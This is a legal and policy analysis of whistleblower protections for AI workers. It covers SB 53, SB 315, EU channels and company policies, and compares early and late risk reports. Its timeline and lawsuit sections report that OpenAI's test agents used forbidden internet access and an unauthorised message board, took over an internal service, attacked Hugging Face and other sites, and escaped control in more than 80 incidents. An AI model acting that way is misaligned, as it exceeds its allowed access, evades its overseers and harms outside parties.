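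Koch and his co-authors see the dismissals as proof that OpenAI cannot be trusted to police itself. The public evidence doesn't go that far, since OpenAI disputes the connection with evaluators and a company can have good reasons to enforce rules on sensitive information. Koch also founded an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers. But the dismissals affect other employees whoever is right. The letter warns that if conduct that was normal last month can now lead to dismissal, everyone has to guess what is allowed. It asks OpenAI to state clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

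### What the law would have covered

Whether any of the three could claim protection in California depends first on what they told people inside OpenAI. All three were probably covered employees, even on the narrow reading, because Korbak studied why the company's newest models had become harder to monitor, Balesni tested models for misaligned behaviour, and Wang helped lead work on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough). If they warned managers that poor monitoring created a specific danger of catastrophe, or reported a violation of law, those disclosures could be protected.

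SB 53 and the state's general whistleblower law would not protect messages to METR or Greenblatt, even if the messages accurately described a grave danger, because neither recipient is a government body or had authority over the researchers. The Senate's AI Whistleblower Protection Act has the same limit on recipients. British law would at least let a tribunal consider whether telling an outsider had been reasonable in the circumstances.

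Korbak's point that talking to METR was his job is a good answer to the charge that he broke company rules, but an employer's permission is not legal protection. An at-will employer can usually dismiss someone even for a conversation it approved.

Wang made no disclosure by opening the email. Telling the executive about it was a report of a security lapse, which SB 53 would cover only if the lapse created a danger of catastrophe or broke the law. The Senate bill might cover the report if the emails could have helped someone steal state-of-the-art AI technology.

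If one of the three made a protected disclosure inside OpenAI, the contributing-factor test would apply. The important questions would be whether the rules on outside contacts were in writing when the researchers acted, and whether OpenAI had dismissed other people for breaking them. An answer to the House members' question about other dismissals could help with the second.

If OpenAI acted only because of the outside contacts, the researchers could be right about every disputed fact and still have no claim under SB 53.

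### Evaluators inside the company

Korbak and colleagues feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or to restrict what outside auditors could see. So far, that has not happened with METR. In mid-November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would each work inside the company within an agreed scope. The four organizations can publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

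Anthropic had announced a similar arrangement a month earlier, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like its own employees have. It cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

An embedded evaluator could solve much of the coding agent problem by talking to the tester, the product engineer and the security engineer in one afternoon. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have kept from senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves, and the dismissals at OpenAI give staff there a reason to.

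The embedded METR staff are less protected than the resident bank examiners to whom Anthropic compares them. Bank examiners work inside the banks they supervise, but they are usually government employees, and a bank cannot send one away for writing a critical report. The embedded evaluators depend on agreements with the companies they examine, and SB 53 does not protect them because they are not the developers' employees.

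California's law does not protect an employee for confiding in an evaluator. Legislators could fix this by adding evaluators who work under a written agreement to the list of people who can receive protected reports. Until they do, a tester in California who wants legal protection should send the finding to a manager or the attorney general before discussing it with an evaluator.

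## Who can receive a report, and what can they do?

The people with the most power over an unreleased model work inside the company building it. A manager or a board can delay a launch for any reason. A state attorney general can demand documents early, but a court usually won't order the company to change anything unless it has broken a law. The EU's AI Office has broader powers, though lawyers disagree about whether those powers cover unreleased models. Outside evaluators and journalists cannot compel a company to do anything, and American law rarely protects employees who report to them.

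The table assumes a covered employee in California who reports a catastrophic danger at a large developer that has broken no law.

| Recipient | Does the law protect the report? | What can the recipient require? | Before release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Yes | Whatever the manager's own authority allows | Yes |
| Anonymous internal channel | Yes, with reasonable cause | Nothing itself, but the company must send monthly updates | Yes |
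| Board | Unclear, if the employee writes to a director | A fix, a delay or a cancelled launch | Yes |
| State attorney general | Yes | Documents, and court orders if the company breaks a law | Documents yes, orders less certain |
| Federal body | Yes, if it counts as a "federal authority" | Depends on the body | Seldom |
| EU AI Office | Not under SB 53 | Information, access for tests, fixes, withdrawal from the market | Disputed |
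| Outside evaluator | No | Only what its contract provides | If the contract allows |
| Press | No | Nothing | No legal power at any stage |

### Managers, the anonymous channel and the board

Under SB 53, as published on FindLaw, a colleague with no authority over the employee can receive a protected report only if they are "another covered employee". California's general law uses the broader phrase "another employee". A tester's email to a vice president who controls the launch date may therefore not be protected under SB 53 if the vice president has no safety duties and does not supervise the tester.

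California and Illinois also require large frontier developers to run an internal process through which covered employees can anonymously report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the state's frontier AI law. Illinois copied California's wording almost exactly. Every month, the company must tell the person who reported how its investigation is going and what it has done. Since the company is not supposed to know who that person is, it will need something like a numbered inbox that both sides can write to. The EU's whistleblower directive gives companies up to three months to report back.

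An employee on a small team may not stay anonymous for long. The Institute for Law & AI thinks companies will probably be able to identify people who use SB 53's anonymous reporting channel, especially if only covered employees have access. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid companies from trying to identify them. The law also leaves open who runs the channel, which could be the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or an executive accused in a report.

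At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This stops managers from withholding a report from them indefinitely, but it can be slow. If an employee reports a danger a week after one quarterly update and six weeks before a model's launch, the directors may not hear of it until about six weeks after the launch.

When a report accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company no longer has to share it with that person. Read literally, though, the law does not forbid the company from sharing it.

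An employee who doesn't want to wait might write to an individual director. SB 53 does not list directors as recipients, so the employee would have to argue that the director has "authority over" them. That argument is plausible for the board as a whole but less so for a single member. Illinois's general Whistleblower Act avoids the problem by naming board members as recipients of protected reports.

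Before a model is released, a company's board can do more about a report than any outside body in the United States. OpenAI's safety and security committee, for example, can halt a release under terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general in 2025. But SB 53 does not require directors to act on the reports they read.

### "Good faith" and "reasonable cause"

California's SB 53 lets covered employees use the channel in good faith but protects them from retaliation only if they had reasonable cause. Suppose a colleague tells a tester that a safety filter has stopped working. The tester honestly believes this and reports it without checking the results, but the colleague had misread a chart. The company works out who sent the report and dismisses the tester. The tester was entitled to use the channel, but a court may decide that a colleague's remark was not reasonable cause, in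 which case SB 53 provides no remedy.

Having two standards has some merit. Reading a weak report takes a company little effort, so it makes sense to let people send one on a hunch. A lawsuit is a much greater burden, and the employer can fairly expect it to rest on more than a sincere belief. But an employee deciding whether to use the channel will mostly want to know what happens if the company identifies them, and under the present wording that depends on how good their evidence turns out to be.

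SB 315 has the same two standards, but they matter less in Illinois because the Whistleblower Act protects good-faith reports to supervisors, officers and board members. California could protect good-faith reports made through the channel and keep the stricter test for reports sent outside the company.

### Can an attorney general act on a danger that breaks no law?

A covered employee in California can warn the attorney general directly or through the state's whistleblower hotline. The Institute for Law & AI argues that the attorney general has "no clear mandate to intervene" unless the company has broken the law. Hotline staff refer calls to the appropriate authority, but there may be no such authority for a danger that no law forbids. California's Office of Emergency Services receives companies' incident reports, but the institute says the office lacks clear power to make companies change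 anything.

This is a fair criticism of SB 53, but the attorney general also has older powers, including the power to investigate. In *Brovelli v. Superior Court* (1961), the California Supreme Court accepted that an agency may investigate without first showing that anyone has broken the law. An employee's warning about an unreleased model could therefore lead to a subpoena, as long as the subject is within the office's authority.

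California's Unfair Competition Law may also help. It bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a court can stop a company that only "proposes to engage" in one. A practice can be unfair without breaking another law, although judges disagree about what "unfair" means.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, used that law against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from models while testing them. It also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

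Bonta's office had served a subpoena on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, outsiders did not know about more than 50 of the incidents, though some employees presumably did.

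Bonta wants court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, the penalties would total only $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court instead counted each person the company misled. The court orders matter more for safety than the penalties under either count.

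OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the incident.

The suit followed a real attack, so it does not prove that California can act before harm. But some of its claims would not require an attack. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its tests under strict control and constant oversight. If that assurance was already false in June, an insider with proof could have given the attorney general a violation to pursue then. Bonta also argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance because they put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. If the court agrees, later attorneys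 general will have a much stronger basis for acting on danger alone.

The institute's criticism is therefore strongest when a company has been honest or has said nothing. If an employee reports a grave danger that the company has never denied, the attorney general has a reason to investigate but may have no case to bring to court.

Another case may test how early a court will intervene. On 12 November, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under the same law. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), asks for an injunction but no damages. It too starts from the July attack. Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property.

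Bonta also has power over OpenAI through a binding agreement the company signed with his office in 2025 so that it could restructure. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which cites Politico. If the committee skipped a review, an employee could report a broken commitment, possibly months before a launch. Bonta could get this agreement because a charity controlled OpenAI, so a similar one would be hard to get from most other developers.

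People who report to an attorney general may never learn what happened next. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputes this, and the California attorney general's office told Fortune (2026) that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. SB 53 requires companies, but not the state, to give monthly updates to people who report to them. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the law also does not guarantee anonymity or confidentiality to people who report outside the company.

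Illinois's SB 315 adds the state's emergency management agency as a recipient. The act exempts employees' reports from public records requests, but the exemption refers to reports made under section 30, while the whistleblower rules are in section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error. The act doesn't let the agency or the attorney general block a model's release because it is dangerous, but the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for later ones.

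New York's attorney general has been the most direct in asking for reports. In September 2026 the office urged AI workers to report "unsafe or illegal" practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The word "unsafe" fits the state's general whistleblower law, which covers dangers as well as illegal conduct.

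### Federal bodies and the EU AI Office

SB 53 protects reports to a "federal authority" without defining the term. The Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Federal Trade Commission can demand documents, but its authority covers unfair and deceptive business practices, so it is in much the same position as a state attorney general. A member of Congress can write to a company, and a committee can issue a subpoena, but neither can stop a launch.

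The EU's AI Office has run an online whistleblower tool since November 2025. People can report anonymously in any official EU language, and an encrypted inbox lets the office ask them further questions without learning who they are. California's law does not guarantee a similar channel for reports to the state.

The office can also do more with a report than an American attorney general can. Under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, test a general-purpose model itself, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can test a model to investigate a systemic risk even without evidence of a breach. If the tests raise a serious and substantiated concern about such a risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce it.

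SB 53 protects some warnings about dangers that California's attorney general may be unable to act on. In Europe, by contrast, the AI Office can act on some dangers that are not breaches, but the EU's whistleblower directive protects only people who report breaches. This gap in protection is smaller for the most capable models, because a developer that ignores a serious danger will often be breaching its duty to reduce systemic risks.

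The power to withdraw a model applies only once the model is on the market. Whether the office can demand information or tests earlier depends on the disputed research exemption.

### Evaluators, auditors and the press

An outside evaluator may understand a technical warning better than any official, but it can require of the developer only what their agreement allows. SB 53 does not protect an employee's report to an outside evaluator, which became a practical concern after OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026.

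From January 2028, Illinois will require large developers to pay an independent auditor each year to check their compliance with SB 315, and to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary. The auditor's report must describe material deviations from the law, and the company must publish a redacted copy. An employee could help the auditor find these deviations by pointing out the relevant files. But SB 315 does not list auditors among the people who can receive a protected report, so the employee would be safer telling the emergency management agency as well.

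The press has no legal power, though publicity can work faster than a regulator. Sayidali and colleagues credit media coverage rather than the law with making OpenAI back down over its exit agreements in 2024. SB 53 does not protect statements to journalists, even when danger is imminent.

Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that US law punishes workers for choosing the wrong audience, and that protection should depend on the warning instead of the channel. It does seem arbitrary that an employee can be protected for sending an accurate test result to one recipient but fired for sending it to another. But the audience matters when the details could help an attacker. The EU's directive offers a better compromise by protecting public disclosure if an authority has failed to act in time, if there is an imminent or manifest danger to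 the public, or if going to the authorities would risk retaliation or a cover-up.

### What the companies promise

Companies can offer more than the law requires, and their published policies differ mainly in how much they say about AI.

**OpenAI**'s *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in October 2024, gives staff an anonymous hotline and confirms their right to report to government agencies. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, any employee can use the policy to report a possible violation of the framework, which covers dangerous abilities during development as well as release. This channel is broader than SB 53's, which is only for covered employees.

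In the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, **Anthropic** promises staff an anonymous way to tell the responsible officer that the company has not followed the policy, and a route to the board if the complaint is about that officer. The policy sets security and safety conditions that apply before a model is released, so staff can report violations at that stage. Anthropic also promises that non-disparagement clauses will not stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, which goes further than SB 53.

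**Google DeepMind** and **Meta** staff are covered by their parent companies' general codes of conduct, which ban retaliation and offer anonymous reporting. The codes cover all kinds of misconduct and are not organised by stage of a model's life. An employee would have to work out whether a worrying test result counts as misconduct.

**xAI**'s *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 has the narrowest wording. It says employees have whistleblower protections when they tell government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety", which would seldom include a danger found halfway through training.

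The EU's voluntary code of practice may make these policies more alike. Its safety chapter gives examples of a healthy risk culture, such as telling staff about the whistleblower policy every year and not retaliating against people who inform the authorities about systemic risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed that chapter in 2025, and Meta refused.

It is usually harder for an employee to sue over a broken promise in a company policy than over a broken law. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks it makes them publish. If a developer wrote a ban on retaliation into its framework and then ignored it, the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, a hundred times the maximum fine for breaking the whistleblower rules. Employees therefore have a good reason to want the ban in the framework, though the larger penalty also gives cautious company lawyers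 a reason to leave it out.

### Confidentiality and the complaints at Google DeepMind

In November 2026, Google DeepMind staff in London objected to a clause that forbids them to criticise Google, even after they leave. Dozens joined a discussion group about the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, according to *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026), which draws on a Washington Post report.

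Google told the Post that it did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left, and that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* reported that Google has started leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

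The account of Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, suggests that the clause can intimidate employees. Liguori resigned on 20 October over Google's work for the Israeli and US governments, then criticised the company publicly despite the clause. Liguori had always been prepared to be fired, but said that "being sued by Google is different" (Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*). Whistleblower law concentrates on dismissal, which no longer threatens someone who has resigned.

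British law voids the clause only where it would block a protected disclosure, and much of what staff want to say may be opinion, or may be about a policy that breaks no law. Google's assurance helps former employees, but it does not cover current ones, and future managers could take a different view. Amending the old contracts would resolve this.

California's SB 53 bars contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it would not stop a developer from enforcing a clause like Google's over a newspaper article.

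Companies have a good security reason to keep some information secret, such as exactly how an agent escaped from a test environment through a flaw they have not yet fixed. SB 315 lets developers remove such details from the documents they publish. They must keep the originals for five years and, as far as security allows, describe what kind of information they removed and why.

That reasoning supports confidentiality agreements, which protect particular information, much more than it supports a ban on criticism. A former employee who says that a company launches models too quickly need not reveal anything an attacker could use. If they did reveal a secret, the company could rely on the confidentiality agreement.

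## What changes when a risk is reported early or late?

An early report gives people more chance to prevent harm, but a late one is easier to prove. Studies of fraud link faster detection to much smaller losses, but nobody has measured the trade-off for AI. An OpenAI team saw warning signs about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, the best-documented AI case.

In this section, a risk is reported "early" if the resulting harm has not yet begun and "late" if it has, whether or not the model is on the market. Harm can begin during testing, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and a model can be on sale for months with a fault that has not yet hurt anyone.

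| | Early report | Late report |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence | Test results and forecasts | Records of what happened, and often victims |
| Chance of a false alarm | Higher | Lower, though the cause may be unclear |
| Cost of correction | A repair, and perhaps a delayed launch | A repair, compensation and sometimes a recall |
| What a recipient can still do | Prevent the harm | Stop it from continuing, penalise the company |
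| Exposure to retaliation | Few people know of the risk, so the reporter is easy to identify | More people know, but the company may have more to hide |
| Ease of proving a legal claim | Harder, because there may be no violation yet | Easier, because a violation is more likely |

An early correction can cost more than a late one. Delaying a launch over a false alarm may cost weeks of revenue, whereas a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it within hours of a complaint.

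The effect of timing on retaliation is the hardest to predict. Someone who objects before a launch may be the only obstacle to a date that managers want to keep. After an accident, the company may face lawsuits and have a stronger motive to silence people, but punishing a witness would also look worse.

### Evidence from fraud

*Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' biennial survey of its members, covers 2,402 cases they investigated in 143 countries and territories between January 2024 and September 2025. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds caught within six months, $100,000 for those that lasted seven to twelve months, and $1.115 million for those that lasted more than five years.

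Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, and employees supplied 55% of the tips. Organisations with a formal way to report fraud detected it after a median of 11 months and had a median loss of $100,000, compared with 17 months and $150,000 at organisations without one.

These figures support early reporting, but much of the pattern arises simply because losses add up over time. Someone who steals $10,000 a month has taken $60,000 after six months and $600,000 after five years. Some AI harms build up in the same way, such as those from a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice every week. The harm from a catastrophe does not, because it may be zero until the day the catastrophe happens.

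The survey also includes only frauds that somebody found and investigated, so it cannot show how many early tips were wrong. The main worry about early warnings in AI is that they may be wrong.

*Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) comes closer to measuring what internal reports achieve. Stubben and Welch analysed nearly two million reports made through the internal systems of more than 1,000 listed US companies. Companies with more reports had fewer government fines and major lawsuits, and the amounts were lower.

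*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, the two researchers' 2018 post on CLS Blue Sky Blog, gives percentages from an earlier version of the study. A company that used its internal whistleblowing system one standard deviation more than another, a fairly large difference, had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4% less in settlements over the next three years. Over one year, it had 3.9% fewer lawsuits and paid 8.9% less.

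Stubben and Welch think that internal reports let managers deal with problems before they become lawsuits. They point out that if more reports simply meant more misconduct, the companies with the most reports would have had more lawsuits. This is a good argument against treating a busy hotline as a bad sign.

The study shows only a correlation. Companies that used their reporting systems heavily were also older and more profitable, and among larger companies, those with weaker governance used them less. A well-run company might receive more reports and face fewer lawsuits without the reports preventing the lawsuits. The reports covered issues ranging from harassment to theft, and the researchers did not compare early reports with late ones.

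### How soon people report, and to whom

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, a US advocacy group, and one from Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. For each, Beri and Baker used interviews and press reports to record what the whistleblower knew, whom they told and what happened to them.

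At least 67% of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing. That year starts at discovery, not when the harm began. In the 19 cases where continuing wrongdoing had a known end, it lasted a median of three years. Someone who reports a problem a week after finding it can still be years late if the company has hidden it well.

Half of the first reports went to someone inside the organisation and half to someone outside. By the last report, at least 83% of the whistleblowers had gone outside. Many had apparently reported to one recipient without result and then turned to a more independent one, so a regulator can receive a warning late even if a manager received it early.

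Other surveys found that a much larger share of whistleblowers reported internally first. *Effects of External Whistleblower Rewards on Internal Reporting* (Iwasaki, 2018) cites three groups of American whistleblowers who could claim a financial reward from the government. In one group, 18 of 22 drug company employees first raised their concerns internally. In another, 96 of 107 employees who had filed fraud suits did so. The figure for the third group was about 83%, though it includes people who knew that their supervisors were already aware of the problem. Beri and Baker's figure may be lower because they chose famous cases, a fifth of which come from intelligence work.

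Iwasaki's hypothesis is that evidence takes time to collect and that a regulator wants more of it than a compliance department does. An employee with a worrying but incomplete finding can therefore take it to a manager long before it would persuade an agency. This fits AI testing well. A tester who has seen a model evade its controls twice has enough evidence to justify a meeting with engineers, but perhaps not a government investigation.

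Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample suffered retaliation, and 20–30% were unjustly dismissed. The figures are ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear. Beri and Baker did not compare retaliation against early and late whistleblowers, and their 30 cases would have been too few for a meaningful comparison.

The paper also notes that its sample includes only people whose reports succeeded in some way, not those who failed or stayed silent. The sample favours famous cases too, and whistleblowers who were punished may get more news coverage. The figures should therefore not be used to predict what will happen to an AI engineer who emails a manager about a test.

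A late report can still be useful. ASU News' *Whistleblowers help regulators bring stiffer penalties* (2017) describes a study of 148 whistleblowing cases. In 135 of them, the researchers did not class the whistleblower as a "tipster". They found that whistleblowers often help most once an investigation has begun, and that penalties were stiffer when a whistleblower was involved. Stiffer penalties help to deter other companies, but they don't help people who have already been harmed.

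### Rewards can favour late reports

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of the penalty, at least as large as the 10–30% that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays. A tester who persuades a company to repair a model before launch would then get no money, because there would be no penalty to share, while a colleague who waited to report the problem until the model had hurt people in violation of the law might get millions.

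This worry has some theoretical support. In Iwasaki's mathematical model, a moderate reward makes internal reporting more common, because the company knows that an employee it ignores may go to the regulator. Above a certain level, the reward is large enough that employees stop warning the company. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes research by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan suggesting that oversized rewards can delay repairs.

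Both results come from theory, and most of the whistleblowers in Iwasaki's three surveys had reported to their employers first despite the prospect of a reward. The SEC can also reduce the reward of someone who deliberately delays reporting. An AI programme could go further by paying a fixed sum for a warning that leads to a repair.

### Uber, Figure AI and Facebook

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing group of Uber's self-driving unit, emailed the unit's head and six other executives and lawyers. According to Efrati's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*, he warned that the software was dangerous and that some backup drivers were badly trained or kept their jobs despite repeated mistakes. SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) reported that he wrote that "a car was damaged nearly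 every other day in February".

Five days later, one of Uber's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A backup driver was behind the wheel, but the automated system was in control, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, a summary by the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash.

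Miller's warning was early, but his evidence was unusually good because the cars were already having minor accidents. The recipients could have taken every car off the road that day. Miller did not predict this particular crash, so acting on his email might not have saved Herzberg, but the email identified weaknesses that mattered. Streetsblog (2019) reported that the investigators found the Arizona test team had no formal safety plan or dedicated safety staff.

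Uber had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one about five months before the crash. An employee who objected then would have given the company much more time to act, but could not have cited the series of damaged cars in February.

Uber later told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). This shows that a repair was possible, though Uber made it knowing exactly what had gone wrong.

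Robert Gruendel's case against Figure AI, which develops humanoid robots, concerns a harm that had not happened. Gruendel led product safety at the company until it dismissed him in September 2025. In a lawsuit he filed that November, he says he had warned executives that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also says a malfunctioning robot had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and calls his allegations false.

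If Gruendel is right, he warned Figure early enough for it to redesign the robots before putting them in people's homes. But he can't cite an injured customer, and if Figure makes the robots safer, he may never be able to show what would otherwise have happened. His measurements are still easier to check than many AI forecasts, because an engineer can repeat a test of how hard a robot's arm hits something.

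Billions of people were already using Facebook's products when Frances Haugen made her disclosures about the company. Haugen, a product manager, left in 2021 with copies of tens of thousands of pages of internal documents. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, complained to the SEC and testified to the Senate that October. According to one of the company's slides, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls.

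Haugen could rely on what users had already told Facebook's researchers, so she did not have to forecast harm. The company still disputed what the research meant, saying that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported such issues and that the studies were small. Facebook paused its plan for a children's version of Instagram within weeks of the first articles, but 33 states did not jointly sue its parent company, Meta, over harm to young users until October 2023.

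The legal route also differed. Haugen's complaints to the SEC alleged that Facebook had misled investors, so she had a violation to report even if the harm to teenagers broke no law. An insider can compare internal research with the many statements a public company makes over years of selling a product. Figure is privately owned and has said much less to the public.

Three cases cannot show which kind of report works better. Miller had the least time and some of the clearest warning signs, while Haugen had extensive documents but could not undo the effects of years of use.

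### Who knew what before the Hugging Face break-in?

The dates in this table come mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on its investigation.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent used an unauthorised message board, and there were cases of forbidden internet access | One internal team at OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led to a cybersecurity test; on-call staff advised that it did not have to stop | OpenAI's security responders |
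| 5 July | A second alert showed that agents had taken control of an internal service, which OpenAI shut down | The responders, though the leaders in charge did not see the significance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an attack but did not know who was behind it |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
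| 20 July | OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced its role | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside evaluators published their reports | The public could read about the earlier warnings |

OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It did not know then that it was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the contact to 16 July.

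The public learned of the attack on Hugging Face three days after it ended, and of OpenAI's role five days after that. The signs from May did not appear in a full public account until about three months later. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that some details were still missing then.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. This does not prove that anyone ignored an obvious disaster, because what the team had seen in May was agents breaking the rules of a test, which is common in AI development. The evidence was much stronger by 5 July, when agents had taken over an internal service. An employee who objected to restarting the tests on 7 July would have had good evidence and four days to persuade someone.

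The alerts reached people whose job was to respond, and those people misjudged them. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that staff kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Whistleblower protection would not have corrected the misjudgment by itself, but it would have mattered if someone had disagreed, been overruled and wanted to tell the attorney general.

How much warning is needed depends on who receives it. OpenAI says its current monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. A day is enough time for an engineer to stop a test, but hardly enough for an attorney general to read the report and request documents.

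Outsiders have examined the early warnings less closely than the attack. Two people from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and METR (2026) says their investigation focused mostly on 7 to 13 July. The public account of what staff knew in May and June therefore depends largely on OpenAI.

The press reported other incidents even later, in September. Koch and his co-authors list these as attacks by agents on a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and US government websites. They say OpenAI kept at least one incident quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. Sam Altman said of the delays that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

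### One hundred early reports and twenty late ones

Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI companies receive 100 early reports, of which 10 are right, and 20 late reports, of which 15 are right. Then 90% of the early reports are false alarms, compared with 25% of the late ones, so the early reports may at first seem not worth the time spent on them.

To compare them properly, we also need to know what a false alarm costs and how much harm a correct report prevents. Assume that:

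- every report, right or wrong, causes a delay that costs $1 million
- each real problem would do $20 million of harm if nobody acted
- a correct early report prevents 90% of that harm, and a correct late one prevents 30%, because some people have already been hurt.

The early reports prevent 10 × $20 million × 0.9 = $180 million of harm and cost $100 million in delays, a net benefit of $80 million. The late reports prevent 15 × $20 million × 0.3 = $90 million and cost $20 million, a net benefit of $70 million. The early reports have a slightly higher net benefit even though nine in ten are wrong.

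The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Net benefit of early reports | Net benefit of late reports |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $80 million | $70 million |
| Each real problem does $10 million of harm | –$10 million | $25 million |
| Each real problem does $1 billion of harm | $8.9 billion | $4.48 billion |
| A late report prevents 60% of the harm | $80 million | $160 million |
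| Only 25 of the early reports cause a delay | $155 million | $70 million |

Early reports are worth having only if the harm from a real problem is large enough relative to the cost of delay. They break even when each real problem would do about $11 million of harm, or 11 times the cost of one delay. Doubling the share of correct reports would strengthen the case for early reporting as much as doubling the harm would. But the harm usually matters more because it can vary far more, from a few embarrassing answers to thousands of deaths.

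Whether it is better to report a risk early or late depends mostly on how much harm a late report can still prevent. If a company can correct a fault quickly and most of the harm is still to come, waiting for better evidence may be sensible. This might be true of a chatbot that gives slightly misleading tax advice. If the harm happens all at once, as it would in an attack with a biological weapon, a late report prevents almost nothing, even with better evidence.

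The last row of the table matters most to a company designing a reporting system. It assumes that engineers can dismiss 75 false alarms with negligible effort, perhaps by repeating a test, without dismissing any correct warnings. In practice they would make mistakes. OpenAI's on-call staff looked into the alert on 27 June and decided that the test could continue.

People who receive too many false alarms may also stop paying attention, which the example leaves out. According to Beri and Baker, the SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and paid awards to 47 people. The other tips weren't necessarily false, since an award also requires a large penalty and may take years. But an agency may have to read that many tips, and Beri and Baker cite an estimate that the SEC had only 30 to 50 staff to do it.

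Nobody knows the false-alarm rate for early warnings about AI. Companies could estimate it by recording each internal warning, what they did about it and whether later tests confirmed the problem. Some correct warnings would still go unconfirmed, because fixing a problem can remove the evidence that it existed.

The law can protect both early and late reports, though the example makes them look like alternatives. Protecting the 100 early reports does not stop anyone from making the 20 late ones, and if the early reports lead to repairs, some of the late ones may be unnecessary.
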